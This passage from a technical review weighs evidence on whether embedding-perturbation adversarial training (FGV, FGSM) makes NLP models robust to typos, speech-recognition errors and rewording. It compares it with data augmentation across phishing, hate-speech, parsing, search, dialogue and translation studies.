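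The same study repeated the test on Snips with the LSTM and artificial noise. FGV raised the clean score by 1.5 points, from 93.9 to 95.4. It raised scores on three kinds of typing and spelling errors by 1.4 to 2.1 points, about as much as on clean text, which is what less overfitting would produce. On requests with irrelevant sentences added, the gain was 5.8 points. Training with random letter changes raised scores on the typing and spelling errors by 10.4 to 22.0 points but lowered the clean score by 0.2 points.

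The Snips experiment provides a small test of whether FGV helps those who already train on misspelled text, as Zhao and colleagues did. Adding FGV to random letter changes lowered the LSTM's score on typos in slot values from 77.7 to 75.9, but raised its score on requests with irrelevant sentences added from 74.0 to 82.1.

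## Does the gain appear in search, parsing and text classification?

Outside dialogue, one-step perturbations of the embeddings have improved results on misspelled emails and search queries but have helped little on reworded questions. In the email and question experiments, training on altered text helped much more. On ordinary text, the average gain from the perturbations is usually below one point and hard to distinguish from chance.

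The experiments on phishing emails, parsers and toxic comments use the FGV step under the name Fast Gradient Method. Those on Bengali comments and search queries use sign steps.

### Phishing emails with scrambled characters

The phishing experiment by Sajad U P has the most useful design, because it tests FGV on its own and on noisy text. He fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. He trained one model normally, one with FGV, one on emails with random character errors, and one with both FGV and character errors. He set aside about 2,800 of the 18,650 emails for testing, used a program to insert, delete or replace characters in them at three rates, and tested all four models on the same altered emails. The table gives accuracy in percent.

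| Training | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 54.5 |
| FGV | 98.0 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| Character errors | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Both | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

FGV left accuracy on clean emails unchanged and prevented 41% of the accuracy loss from noise at the lowest noise rate, 26% at the middle rate and 14% at the highest. The gradient argument predicts this pattern, because fewer altered words mean a smaller total shift in the embeddings. Training on character errors prevented 76% to 89% of the loss.

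The FGV model's six-point gain at the highest error rate has limited practical value. At that rate, 20% of characters change and about two thirds of five-letter words contain an error. The FGV model does only as well as a program that calls every email legitimate, which would be right about 61% of the time, and the ordinary model does worse.

The perturbation may also not have caused the gain. If DistilBERT's embeddings are about as long as BERT's, the perturbation was only about 0.04% of their length. The second forward pass would then almost repeat the first, except that dropout probably zeroed different values. A control with ε set to zero would separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the second pass. The gain at the 10% rate is about 100 emails, too many to attribute to the choice of test emails, but each model was trained only once, and another random seed might give a different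 gap.

Adding FGV to training on character errors gained another 0.3, 0.6 and 1.6 points at the three noise rates, or about 8, 17 and 45 emails. Sajad U P concludes that the methods complement each other. The Snips experiment in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* suggests the opposite for typos in slot values. On a second collection of 39,154 emails, the combined training raised accuracy at the highest noise rate from 67.6% to 95.7%. That comparison doesn't include a model trained with only FGV or only character errors, so we can't tell which of them helped.

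The comparison favours training on character errors, because the training and test emails contain the same three kinds of change. Some replacements imitate disguises, such as "acc0unt", that spammers might use to get past a filter. The test measures resistance to random damage, which resembles typos more than an attack does but is not taken from people's actual typing mistakes.

### Bengali comments without a separate noise test

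Hoque and colleagues say that adversarial training made their hate-speech classifier more resilient to typos and informal language. Their evidence is its score on the ordinary test set. The 10,200 test comments come from YouTube and surely contain typos, but they report no separate score for misspelled comments and no test with added errors.

Their results allow ten comparisons between models with and without FGSM on two tasks, naming the type of hate and naming its target. All the models in the table below apparently use five-fold training, which combines models trained on different parts of the data. The normalizer applies rules that make spelling more uniform before tokenization. The scores are micro F1, which here equals accuracy.

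| Task | Model | Normalizer | Without FGSM | With FGSM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | BanglaBERT | No | 72.05 | 72.17 | +0.12 |
| Type | MuRIL | No | 71.88 | 71.90 | +0.02 |
| Type | BanglaBERT | Yes | 71.14 | 72.33 | +1.19 |
| Type | MuRIL | Yes | 72.30 | 71.31 | −0.99 |
| Target | BanglaBERT | No | 71.85 | 72.25 | +0.40 |
| Target | MuRIL | No | 73.44 | 72.92 | −0.52 |
| Target | XLM-R-large | No | 68.07 | 73.28 | +5.21 |
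| Target | BanglaBERT | Yes | 72.89 | 73.12 | +0.23 |
| Target | MuRIL | Yes | 73.44 | 72.95 | −0.49 |
| Target | XLM-R-large | Yes | 71.66 | 72.17 | +0.51 |

The median change is +0.2 points. On average, BanglaBERT gained 0.5 points and MuRIL lost 0.5. With this many comments, a score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

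The one large gain probably comes from a bad baseline. XLM-R-large scored 71.2 on the target task with plain fine-tuning, but only 68.1 after five-fold training, which helped the other two models. Something probably went wrong in that run, and the recovery is counted as a gain from FGSM. With FGSM, the model scored 73.28, which matches the team's official third-place result, but MuRIL scored slightly higher without FGSM.

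FGSM gave BanglaBERT an average gain of 0.3 points without the normalizer and 0.7 with it. If FGSM helped with irregular spelling, the gain should be larger without the normalizer, since the text hasn't been cleaned up first. These differences are also small enough to be chance, but they don't support the claim about typos.

Hoque and colleagues tried adding labelled comments from other collections, which improved the development score but did badly on the test set. They didn't add misspelled copies of their own comments, so their experiment offers no comparison with typo augmentation.

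*AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), which describes a classifier for Chinese scholarly text, notes that pretrained models are now strong enough that many apparent gains disappear when the baseline uses the same model. Its classifier includes FGV as a form of regularization that adds little computation, and its baselines use the same pretrained model, training budget and random seeds. The Bengali comparisons match the model but don't report repeated runs, and without those, one weak baseline can produce an apparent five-point gain.

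### Parsing reworded questions

A semantic parser turns a question into a formula that a program can run on a database. For "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density", the formula picks the state with the highest density and returns its capital. The usual metric gives credit only for exact matches, so a formula with one wrong term gets no credit.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, compared FGV, projected gradient descent (PGD, which takes several gradient steps) and data augmentation on three parsers. The questions came from three datasets, covering job listings (JOBS), US geography (GeoQuery) and flights (ATIS). The parsers predate the use of large language models for this task, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

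The researchers altered the test questions in six ways. Three insert, delete or replace function words such as "the" and "from", and a fourth replaces other words with similar ones. The fifth translates a question into another language and back, and the sixth reorders it. For the three kinds of change that were more likely to alter a question's meaning, they kept a question only if at least two of three crowd workers agreed that its meaning was the same. They discarded 39% of the reordered questions this way.

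None of the six is a spelling error, though some resemble slips. One altered question about a fare contains "from from toronto", a common typing mistake. Such changes did little damage. The parser Coarse2Fine scored 87.6% on a group of GeoQuery questions and 85.2% after the researchers inserted a function word. On questions that they reordered, its score fell from 90.8% to 48.9%.

Augmentation worked better than FGV or PGD. It improved Coarse2Fine on all three of Huang and colleagues' measures of robustness, even though nobody had checked the altered training questions and many had changed meaning. FGV and PGD "hardly work except on JOBS", where they raised accuracy on the altered questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that gradient perturbations don't capture changes that preserve a sentence's meaning. As with the phishing emails, the same methods produced the training and test alterations,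 which gives augmentation an advantage.

On the original questions, the ranking was different. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Parser | Ordinary | FGV | PGD | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOBS | Seq2Seq | 87.1 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 87.7 |
| JOBS | Coarse2Fine | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| JOBS | TranX | 87.1 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| GeoQuery | Seq2Seq | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
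| GeoQuery | Coarse2Fine | 86.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| GeoQuery | TranX | 86.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| ATIS | Seq2Seq | 73.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| ATIS | Coarse2Fine | 86.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| ATIS | TranX | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

FGV raised scores by an average of 0.8 points and PGD by 0.4, while augmentation gave no average gain. But FGV's individual changes ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 7.1, so its average means little. The JOBS test has only 140 questions, so TranX's 4.2-point gain there comes from about six questions. Coarse2Fine lost about six points on ATIS with every method, which suggests a problem with the training setup rather than the perturbations.

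### Search queries with typos

Search engines often use a fast ranker to pick candidates from the whole collection and a slower model to put them in order. If a typo makes the ranker miss a document, the slower model can't recover it. Queries are also short, so one typo can damage a large part of the input.

Lupart and Clinchant (2023) used FGSM to train two kinds of BERT-based ranker. A dense ranker turns the query and each document into vectors and compares them, while a sparse ranker weights words in its vocabulary and measures the overlap between query and document. Both kinds were trained with and without distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the scores of a stronger one. FGSM improved several of these rankers on ordinary queries, on kinds of text not found in the training data, and on queries with typos.

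The procedure is the same as in classification, but the loss compares documents instead of labels. For example, a ranker might give the relevant document a score of 4 and two others scores of 2 and 1. Converting these scores to probabilities gives the relevant document 84%, for a loss of 0.17. If a perturbation of the query lowers the relevant document's score to 3.5 and raises the next document's to 2.5, the probability falls to 69% and the loss rises to 0.37. The update then widens the gap between the two scores again.

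Search may benefit more from this training than classification does. A classifier's answer changes only if an error moves the input across the boundary between two labels. In search, many documents often have nearly equal scores, so even a small shift can change which ones rank at the top. However, a typo that splits a rare name into fragments still causes a large shift.

Results on ordinary queries improved too, so part of the gain on typos may come from a better ranker overall. Lupart and Clinchant present FGSM as another option alongside typo augmentation and tokenizers that handle misspellings better, but an improvement over ordinary training doesn't show that FGSM beats either of them.

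Typo augmentation was already well developed in search by 2022. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a method that adds a typo to each training query with 50% probability. A later version of the method also trains the ranker to produce similar rankings for the original and altered queries. This resembles virtual adversarial training, but uses actual misspellings instead of shifted embeddings.

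*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) combines augmentation with a contrastive loss on queries and their misspelled copies, which worked better than either method alone. How much a typo hurt retrieval depended on which word contained it.

Many newer rankers use large language models instead of BERT. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) measures how much their results worsen under five kinds of change to the query, including paraphrasing. It uses nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Repeating these measurements on rankers trained with and without FGSM would show whether the 2023 result still holds.

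### Altered text must resemble the errors

A weakness of training on altered text is that someone has to choose the alterations. Huang and colleagues also tried an older augmentation that joins two random training questions into one, but it did not significantly improve performance on original or altered questions. Extra training examples alone were therefore not enough, and the gains from their own augmentation probably came from how closely it matched the test.

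*When Is Noise Response Universal* (2026) finds a similar limit in current models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Training them on character errors helped only with character errors. Training on a mixture of character, keyboard and word errors protected just as well against character errors and also kept the models robust to word changes.

The same work tests language models by comparing their output probabilities for clean and noisy text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training on noisy text cut the average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Under word noise, the divergence started at 0.17 and barely changed. The benefit carried over to real tasks only when they depended on all the probabilities rather than just the top answer. More stable probabilities, including any gained from FGV, may therefore not produce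 more correct answers.

In principle, perturbing the embeddings removes the need to choose which alterations to train on, since the gradient gives the harmful direction. This is difficult to apply to typos because they can change the number of tokens, as *Robust Encodings* (2020) also notes. Its baseline for typos was plain augmentation, with four randomly altered copies of each training example.

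Cohen and colleagues get around this with SDBN-h, their variant for misspellings, which splits each batch. One part gets the usual shift in the embeddings, and each sentence in the other part gets the one-character change estimated to raise the loss most. The estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the original and misspelled embeddings. When the number of tokens changes, the program must first align the two sequences, and the words after the typo may no longer match their counterparts. The estimate is probably rough in those cases, but the model still trains on a real misspelling.

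### Results by type of test

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested toxic-comment classifiers on word substitutions chosen because they had already fooled the ordinarily trained classifiers, so those classifiers scored almost zero by design. The table sorts the results of the five experiments by test text.

| Test text | Experiment | Change with one-step training | Training on altered text |
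|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sajad U P | None | −0.1 points |
| Ordinary, with natural typos | Hoque and colleagues | Median of +0.2 points | No typo augmentation |
| Ordinary | Huang and colleagues | Average of +0.8 points | Average of 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Furniturewala and Zubiaga | +0.1 to +0.8 points | −10.9 to +0.5 points |
| Ordinary | Lupart and Clinchant | Better for several rankers | |
| Queries with typos | Lupart and Clinchant | Better for several rankers | |
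| Random character errors | Sajad U P | +1.5 to +6.0 points | +2.7 to +37.1 points |
| Reworded questions | Huang and colleagues | Little, except on JOBS | Better on all three sets |
| Chosen word substitutions | Furniturewala and Zubiaga | From about 0% to 35–69% | From about 0% to 45–66% |

FGV gains the most by far on the chosen substitutions, which contain correctly spelled words and so leave most of the tokens intact. The same classifiers gained less than one point on ordinary comments. Even that gain may overstate FGV's effect, because the FGV models could train for up to ten epochs and the ordinary models for only three.

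## Does it help with speech-recognition errors?

FGV training might help more with speech-recognition errors than with typos, because recognisers output correctly spelled words and one-step training helped toxic-comment classifiers most when the altered words were correctly spelled. Few experiments have tested this on real recogniser output. In most of them, embedding perturbations improved scores by about one to two points, and scores on clean text often rose by a similar amount.

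### The errors follow sound and can change the length

In one conversation from RADDLE, the dialogue benchmark by Peng and colleagues, the recogniser turned "entrance fee" into "entrance phi" and "postcode" into "postcard". It also dropped the "a" from "tour a college" and turned "no, that's it" into "i know that's it uh".

*Towards an ASR Error Robust Spoken Language Understanding System* (Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, 2020) describes three common errors in Amazon's Alexa. It confuses words that sound the same ("sail" and "sale"), splits compounds ("outdoors" becomes "out doors") and mixes up similar sounds ("coal" becomes "call"). Even a small error can change the intent Alexa detects. If "buy the first item" is transcribed as "by the first item", Alexa may no longer treat it as a shopping request.

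Word embeddings mostly reflect how people use words, not how the words sound. The embedding of "fee" is probably close to that of "price" and far from that of "phi", so a small perturbation of "fee" poorly imitates a speech recognizer confusing "fee" with "phi". The input gradient also contains no information about which words sound alike.

Added and missing words are a more basic problem because, like typos that split a word, they change the number of embeddings. FGV perturbs the five embeddings of "book a table in Boston", so no choice of ε can produce "book table in Boston", which has four, or "book a table in bossed in", which has six. In their FreeLB paper, Zhu and colleagues call an attack on embeddings "strictly stronger" than one on text because embeddings can move to points that don't match any word. Their claim holds only for changes that keep the number of tokens the same, and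 only if ε is large enough to reach the new words' embeddings.

Training on altered text avoids the problem because the program can delete or insert words. In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, deleting random words raised BERT's F1 score on speech-recognition errors by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for FGV and 3.0 for replacing words with sound-alikes. With the LSTM, FGV did slightly better than both other methods. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

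The length argument also applies only to added or dropped words. Recognisers substitute words more often, and a missing "a" rarely matters. For substitutions, the main obstacles are the size and direction of the shift.

### Which studies used real transcripts?

Peng and colleagues tested SOLOIST, a language model with extra pretraining on dialogue, on their transcripts of noisy synthetic speech. Averaged over four subject areas, it offered a suitable hotel, train or other result 78% of the time with clean text. This fell to 71% when the recogniser got 20% of the words wrong, and to 67% when it got 30% wrong.

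They suggested adversarial training as a possible remedy. Perturbing the embeddings over several gradient steps during training raised the share of turns in which SOLOIST got all the user's requirements right from 36.8% to 39.0% on text with speech-recognition errors, and from 53.2% to 55.5% on clean text. The gap between the two therefore stayed about the same. In the Noise-BERT ablation, FGV also helped slightly less on speech errors than on clean text.

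In *Adversarial Knowledge Distillation For Robust Spoken Language Understanding*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2022) combined adversarial training with distillation from a large model. They report a significant improvement over strong baselines on requests from a real spoken dialogue system and on existing datasets. The improvement on real requests is encouraging, but distillation improves small models even without adversarial training, so the combined result is weak evidence about the effect of the perturbations alone.

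Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the exact FGV formula in *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, but their noisy requests came from a program that added, changed or deleted letters, not from speech recognition. One of their two datasets, ATIS, began as recordings of people booking flights, so they could have tested on real transcripts.

The method adds the intent loss to the slot loss and calculates one perturbation from the total. Because the perturbation can affect the two losses very differently, the method also adds a penalty equal to the difference between their relative increases. If the perturbation raises the intent loss from 0.10 to 0.15 (50%) and the slot loss from 1.0 to 1.2 (20%), the penalty is 0.3. On ATIS requests with one misspelled slot word, FGV raised an LSTM's slot F1 from 82.9 to 88.3, and adding the penalty raised it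 to 93.5. When a neighbouring word was misspelled too, the gain disappeared, with scores of 77.2 without FGV, 75.8 with it and 77.1 with the penalty added. BERT gained much less, though its perturbation was applied to the final layer instead of the word embeddings.

Their result on words that never appeared in the training requests is slightly closer to speech errors, since a misheard word such as "phi" may be one of these. On Snips, the same LSTM labelled 77.2% of unseen words correctly with ordinary training, 80.8% with FGV and 84.8% with the penalty. But those words fitted their sentences, which misheard words often don't.

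The Facebook study *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested reworded requests, not speech errors or embedding perturbations. The researchers translated requests about weather and alarms into Czech or Spanish and back, and generated other variations with a noisy text model. They kept variations that changed the predicted intent and labelled them by hand. Training on back-translated requests raised average accuracy on this test from 29.2% to 40.3%. Adding a loss that keeps the model's scores similar for a request and its paraphrase raised it only to 41.3%, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 86.4% to 83.6%.

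*Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison between gradient perturbations and altered text. The team, most of whom worked at Amazon, had real recogniser output from users of a German-language voice assistant. They looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings that the classifier labelled differently, then trained the text generator T5 to turn one into the other. In an example from the Snips dataset, "add this song to blues roots" became "add this tune to my blues playlist", which the classifier mistook for a request to play music.

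The original German classifier got only 15% of the generated sentences right. FGSM training raised this to about 25%, and training on generated sentences raised it to about 85%. Both methods lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about one point. On MASSIVE, a public set of assistant requests, training on generated sentences improved accuracy by 25 points, while FGSM training didn't improve it.

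The comparison favours the generated sentences, because the same generator produced the training and test examples. The test also measures resistance to rewording. The generator learned from recogniser output, so it may have reproduced some recognition errors, but Le and colleagues didn't score those errors separately.

| Study | Training | Test text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* | FGV | Recogniser output from synthetic speech, 30% word error rate | 1.0 F1 points (BERT), 1.9 (LSTM) |
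| Peng and colleagues | Multi-step perturbations | The same kind of transcripts | 2.2 points |
| Wang, Ling and colleagues | Adversarial training and distillation | Requests from a real spoken dialogue system, and existing datasets | "Significant" |
| Cao and colleagues | FGV with the extra penalty | Artificial letter changes | 0.3 to 2.8 slot F1 points (BERT) |
| Einolghozati and colleagues | Paraphrases and a similarity loss | Machine-made paraphrases | 12.1 points |
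| Le and colleagues | FGSM | Machine-made paraphrases | 10 points (German), none (MASSIVE) |

### Training on the recogniser's own output

Ruan and colleagues replaced the computed perturbation with the recogniser's actual output. Their loss for intents resembles virtual adversarial training. It includes the ordinary loss on the correct transcript and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's intent probabilities for the correct and recognised text. The two texts can have different lengths because the classifier produces one set of probabilities per request.

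Slot labels are harder because each word has its own label. Suppose the recogniser drops "york" from "play welcome to new york by taylor swift". The program copies the label "artist" to "taylor swift", which is unchanged, and marks "welcome to new" as uncertain. Training adds the probabilities of all labellings that agree with the known labels. If two such labellings have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the loss uses 90%, so the model isn't penalised for choosing either one.

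They ran a recogniser on the original ATIS recordings and made two sets of transcripts, with word error rates of 3.5% and 4.0%. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Training | Correct text | 3.5% errors | 4.0% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | Ordinary | 97.1 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Intents | With recogniser output | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Slots | Ordinary | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Slots | With recogniser output | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

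Training on recogniser output recovered more than half of the small loss in intent accuracy at the lower error rate. But the test set has only 893 requests, so the gain is about four more requests classified correctly.

The evidence from Alexa is stronger because the dataset contains a few million requests. Adding recognised text to the training data improved the intent score on recognised text by 1.8% relative to the baseline. Using the divergence instead improved it by 4.4%, and also raised the score on correct text by 0.9%. When Ruan and colleagues trained only on recognised text, the score on correct text fell by 3.8%. They therefore count a method as more robust only if it improves results on recognised text without making them worse on correct text. This standard would also suit FGV experiments.

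The relative gains for slots on recognised text ranged from 0.9% for music requests to 10.7% for notifications. However, the score counts only slots whose words were all recognised correctly. If "Boston" were misrecognised as "Austin", the request would be scored only on its other slots, so these figures exclude some of the most harmful errors.

This training needs a recogniser and a supply of speech, and Ruan and colleagues point out that a recogniser's errors change whenever its developers update it. FGV has an advantage here because it needs only the correct text. Real transcripts take less work to use if they don't need labels. *Learning ASR-Robust Contextualized Embeddings for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) describes first fine-tuning a language model on unlabelled recogniser output, then training the intent classifier on labelled correct transcripts.

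Another alternative is contrastive training, which Chang and Chen (2022) used in *Contrastive Learning for Improving ASR Robustness in Spoken Language Understanding* to make the vector for a whole request less sensitive to recognition errors. Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues argue in *PCAD* that such methods often choose the wrong examples to push apart and should treat correct transcripts and speech-recogniser output differently.

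### Using the gradient to choose a real word

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Improving NMT Robustness to ASR Errors with Confusion Sets*, trained Chinese-to-English translation models on word substitutions that a speech recogniser had actually made. They collected these by aligning the recogniser's output with correct transcripts. A word's confusion set contains every word the recogniser had substituted for it. If the recogniser had transcribed "Boston" sometimes as "Austin" and sometimes as "bossed", those two words would form the set for "Boston".

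During training, the program selects a fifth of the tokens at random and replaces each with a word from its confusion set. The gradient helps to choose which word. For a candidate whose embedding differs from the original by d, the program calculates

‖d‖² + 2λ (g · d)

where g is the part of the input gradient for that token and λ is a fixed number. The candidate with the highest result replaces the original. The first term favours words with distant embeddings, because Wang, Chen and colleagues want training to bring confusable words closer together. The second term contains the same first-order estimate of the rise in loss as FGV, so it favours words that should harm the translation.

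Suppose g is (3, 4), and the embeddings of "Austin" and "bossed" differ from that of "Boston" by (1, 1) and (−2, 0). With λ = 0, the score is just the squared distance, so "bossed" wins by 4 to 2. With λ = 0.1, "Austin" scores 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.4 and "bossed" scores 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so "Austin" wins. The gradient-based estimate may be inaccurate over such a distance, but it is used only to rank the candidates. The model then trains on the embedding of a real word rather than an invented vector.

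The method was tested on a collection of Chinese speech with a word error rate of about 28%. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Correct transcript | Recogniser output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Randomly chosen replacement words | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Earlier method guided by the gradient | 20.9 | 15.8 |
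| Error patterns learned from a recogniser | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| Confusion sets, distance and gradient | 21.2 | 16.7 |

The earlier gradient method helped least on real transcripts, even less than random replacements. The fourth row is the method that Martucci, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Lexical Modeling of ASR Errors for Robust Speech Translation*. It estimates from recogniser data which edits affect each word and which words replace it, without using the gradient. So knowing the recogniser's typical errors seems more useful than using the gradient, although the best result used both. Small values of λ worked best.

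The new method gained 1.2 points on real transcripts, compared with 4.8 and 3.0 on two tests with artificial errors. The artificial errors came from the same confusion sets as the training errors, which probably explains much of the difference. The real test may also be slightly too favourable, because Wang, Chen and colleagues built the confusion sets from the whole speech collection, apparently including the test sentences. The sets contain only substitutions, so the method doesn't prepare a model for missing or added words.

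Using pronunciation alone was not enough either. Four earlier methods that used pronunciation lost 0.3 to 2.8 BLEU points on artificial errors with identical-sounding words, but 3.7 to 4.8 points on errors from the confusion sets. The confusion-set method lost 0.9 points on the first kind of error and 1.4 on the second. A recogniser can also confuse words that only sound similar, such as the Chinese words for "body" (shēn) and "first" (xiān).

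### What do newer systems do?

Recent work with large language models mostly tries to repair the transcript or improve the recogniser. The 2025 survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* covers many methods in which a language model corrects the recogniser's output. Some add confidence scores or information from the audio, and one uses pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds. Embedding perturbations seem to be no longer used in this work, but they are still used for other kinds of noise, as in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiments with character and word errors.

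*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) describes this approach for West Frisian, a language spoken in the Netherlands. The open model Qwen3-8B receives the recogniser's five best guesses for each recording and produces one corrected transcript. The researchers prompted the model to make corrections that stay close to the original in sound. They also fine-tuned it on the recogniser's guesses for the training recordings, so it learned from real errors.

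Giving the model several of the speech recognizer's guesses can restore information that a single transcript has lost. If the first guess is "book a table in Austin" and the second is "book a table in Boston", the model has the right city among its options, and earlier messages may show which one the user meant. FGV training can't recover the lost information because it only changes how a model responds to the transcript it receives.

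A language model can also help to train the recogniser. In *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback* (2025), it scores the recogniser's possible transcripts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the recogniser based on those scores, without labelled recordings. Pulikodan and colleagues propose a new measure for recognisers that supply text to language models, because the word error rate counts every wrong word equally even though the models can correct some errors themselves.

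## On which errors, models and training methods does it fail?

Embedding perturbations fail most clearly on misspellings that split a word into unfamiliar tokens. They also bring almost no benefit to full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and they have made some text generators worse. Most of this evidence comes from *Small Data, Big Noise* (July 2026), in which Cohen and colleagues trained models on small datasets and tested them on noisy text.

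The study's main experiments use sign steps with an ε of 0.0001, so they apply to FGV only indirectly. On clean Banking77 questions, FGV gave at best about 60% of the sign step's gain over ordinary training, and a step that changes only the entry with the largest gradient gave about a quarter. Cohen and colleagues did not repeat the noisy tests with FGV.

FGV worked best with longer steps than the sign method, but even these are probably too short to reach misspellings. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas et al., 2020), which introduced Banking77, reports an average of 12 words per question, or perhaps 15 tokens. A sign step of 0.0001 per embedding entry moves such a question by about 0.01 in total, while FGV still worked well with an ε of 1. But sign steps with a total length of about 1 cut accuracy to 4.4%, so the FGV program probably divides by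 the gradient length for the whole batch of 32 questions. Each question would then move by only about 0.18, while typical BERT embeddings are 1.1 to 2.0 apart.

### Errors that break a token

A character edit breaks a token if it makes the tokenizer split a word that was one token. In Cohen and colleagues' examples, "card" is one token, but "crd" becomes "c" and "rd", and "reactviate" becomes "react", "via" and "te". The embeddings of these pieces are largely unrelated to that of the original word, and "via" has a meaning of its own. Replacing "purchase" with "buy" also changes the embeddings, but the model still receives a familiar word.

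How much noise harms a model depends on its tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that those with more whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of tokens. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split clean and misspelled text more consistently.

Cohen and colleagues compared the embeddings of clean and altered sentences in two ways, and the results are hard to reconcile. On the two-dimensional plot described earlier, most word edits lie near the clean sentences, but many character edits lie outside the region that the training is supposed to cover. When they subtracted each clean sentence's embedding from that of its noisy version, entry by entry, every kind of noise, including character edits, caused small shifts of similar size. Averaging may explain the difference.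 If a sentence's embedding is the average over its tokens, one altered word among 12 barely changes it, even if that word's own embedding changes a lot.

Accuracy is a more useful measure than either kind of distance. BLESS is a dataset of word pairs, and the model must identify how the two words are related, for example that a car is a kind of vehicle. Cohen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3, a later model of the same type as BERT, on 1,000 clean pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

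| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81 ± 0.29 | 60.67 ± 2.19 | 56.82 ± 2.38 | 68.51 ± 2.75 |
| Sign steps | 89.83 ± 0.24 | 60.84 ± 1.85 | 57.22 ± 2.84 | 68.66 ± 2.27 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 89.08 ± 0.54 | 61.19 ± 0.89 | 57.22 ± 0.82 | 69.42 ± 1.29 |
| Gradient-chosen misspellings (SDBN-h) | 89.61 ± 0.30 | 65.14 ± 1.19 | 62.80 ± 1.47 | 72.54 ± 1.05 |

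Training with sign steps improved scores by less than half a point on each kind of error, while repeated runs varied by about two points. Random noise did at least as well. BLESS is an unusually hard test because it uses pairs of words, with no surrounding sentence to help the model interpret a misspelling. The training might help more on longer requests, which provide more context.

### Using the gradient to choose a misspelling

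SDBN-h, in the last row of the table, uses the gradient to choose a real misspelling. For each sentence it handles this way, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the clean sentence and calculates the input gradient g.
2. It picks one of seven kinds of edit at random. These delete, swap, double or insert characters, replace a character with one that sounds or looks similar, or change its case.
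3. It applies that edit at every position in turn. Deleting a letter from "card" gives "ard", "crd", "cad" or "car".
4. It looks up the embeddings of each variant and subtracts the clean embeddings to get a difference d.
5. It calculates g · d, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss.
6. It trains on the variant with the highest estimate, keeping the original label.

Suppose g is (3, 4) and, to keep the example simple, each variant has a single embedding of two numbers.

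| Variant | d | g · d |
|---|---|---|
| "ard" | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.7 |
| "crd" | (0.4, 0.5) | 3.2 |
| "cad" | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.6 |
| "car" | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.0 |

The program trains on "crd". If "car" had scored highest, the model would have learned to treat a question about a car as one about a card, because the rule doesn't check whether an edit changes the meaning. Scoring the variants takes little compute because it needs only their embeddings, not a full run of the model. With LoRA, a training step took 171 milliseconds, compared with 163 for sign steps.

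When an edit changes the number of tokens, the tokens after it no longer line up with those in the original text, which adds large, fairly random amounts to the estimate. The edit with the highest estimate may then be an early one rather than a harmful one. The published pseudocode has no step for aligning the original and edited texts.

Even so, SDBN-h gained 4.0 to 6.0 points on BLESS, clearly more than the spread. This gain recovered 15% to 19% of the accuracy lost to character errors. Training on random character errors recovered far more in Sajad U P's phishing experiment, though an email contains many more clues than a pair of words.

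It's unclear how much of the gain comes from using the gradient. The seven kinds of edit used in training include all three used in the test, and the BLESS comparison has no model trained on randomly chosen misspellings, so seeing misspelled words during training could explain the whole improvement.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had already used gradients to choose edits, both to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time and to train them to resist such attacks. In these classifiers, replacing a letter swaps one character's vector for another and leaves the length unchanged, so the problem of aligning tokens doesn't arise.

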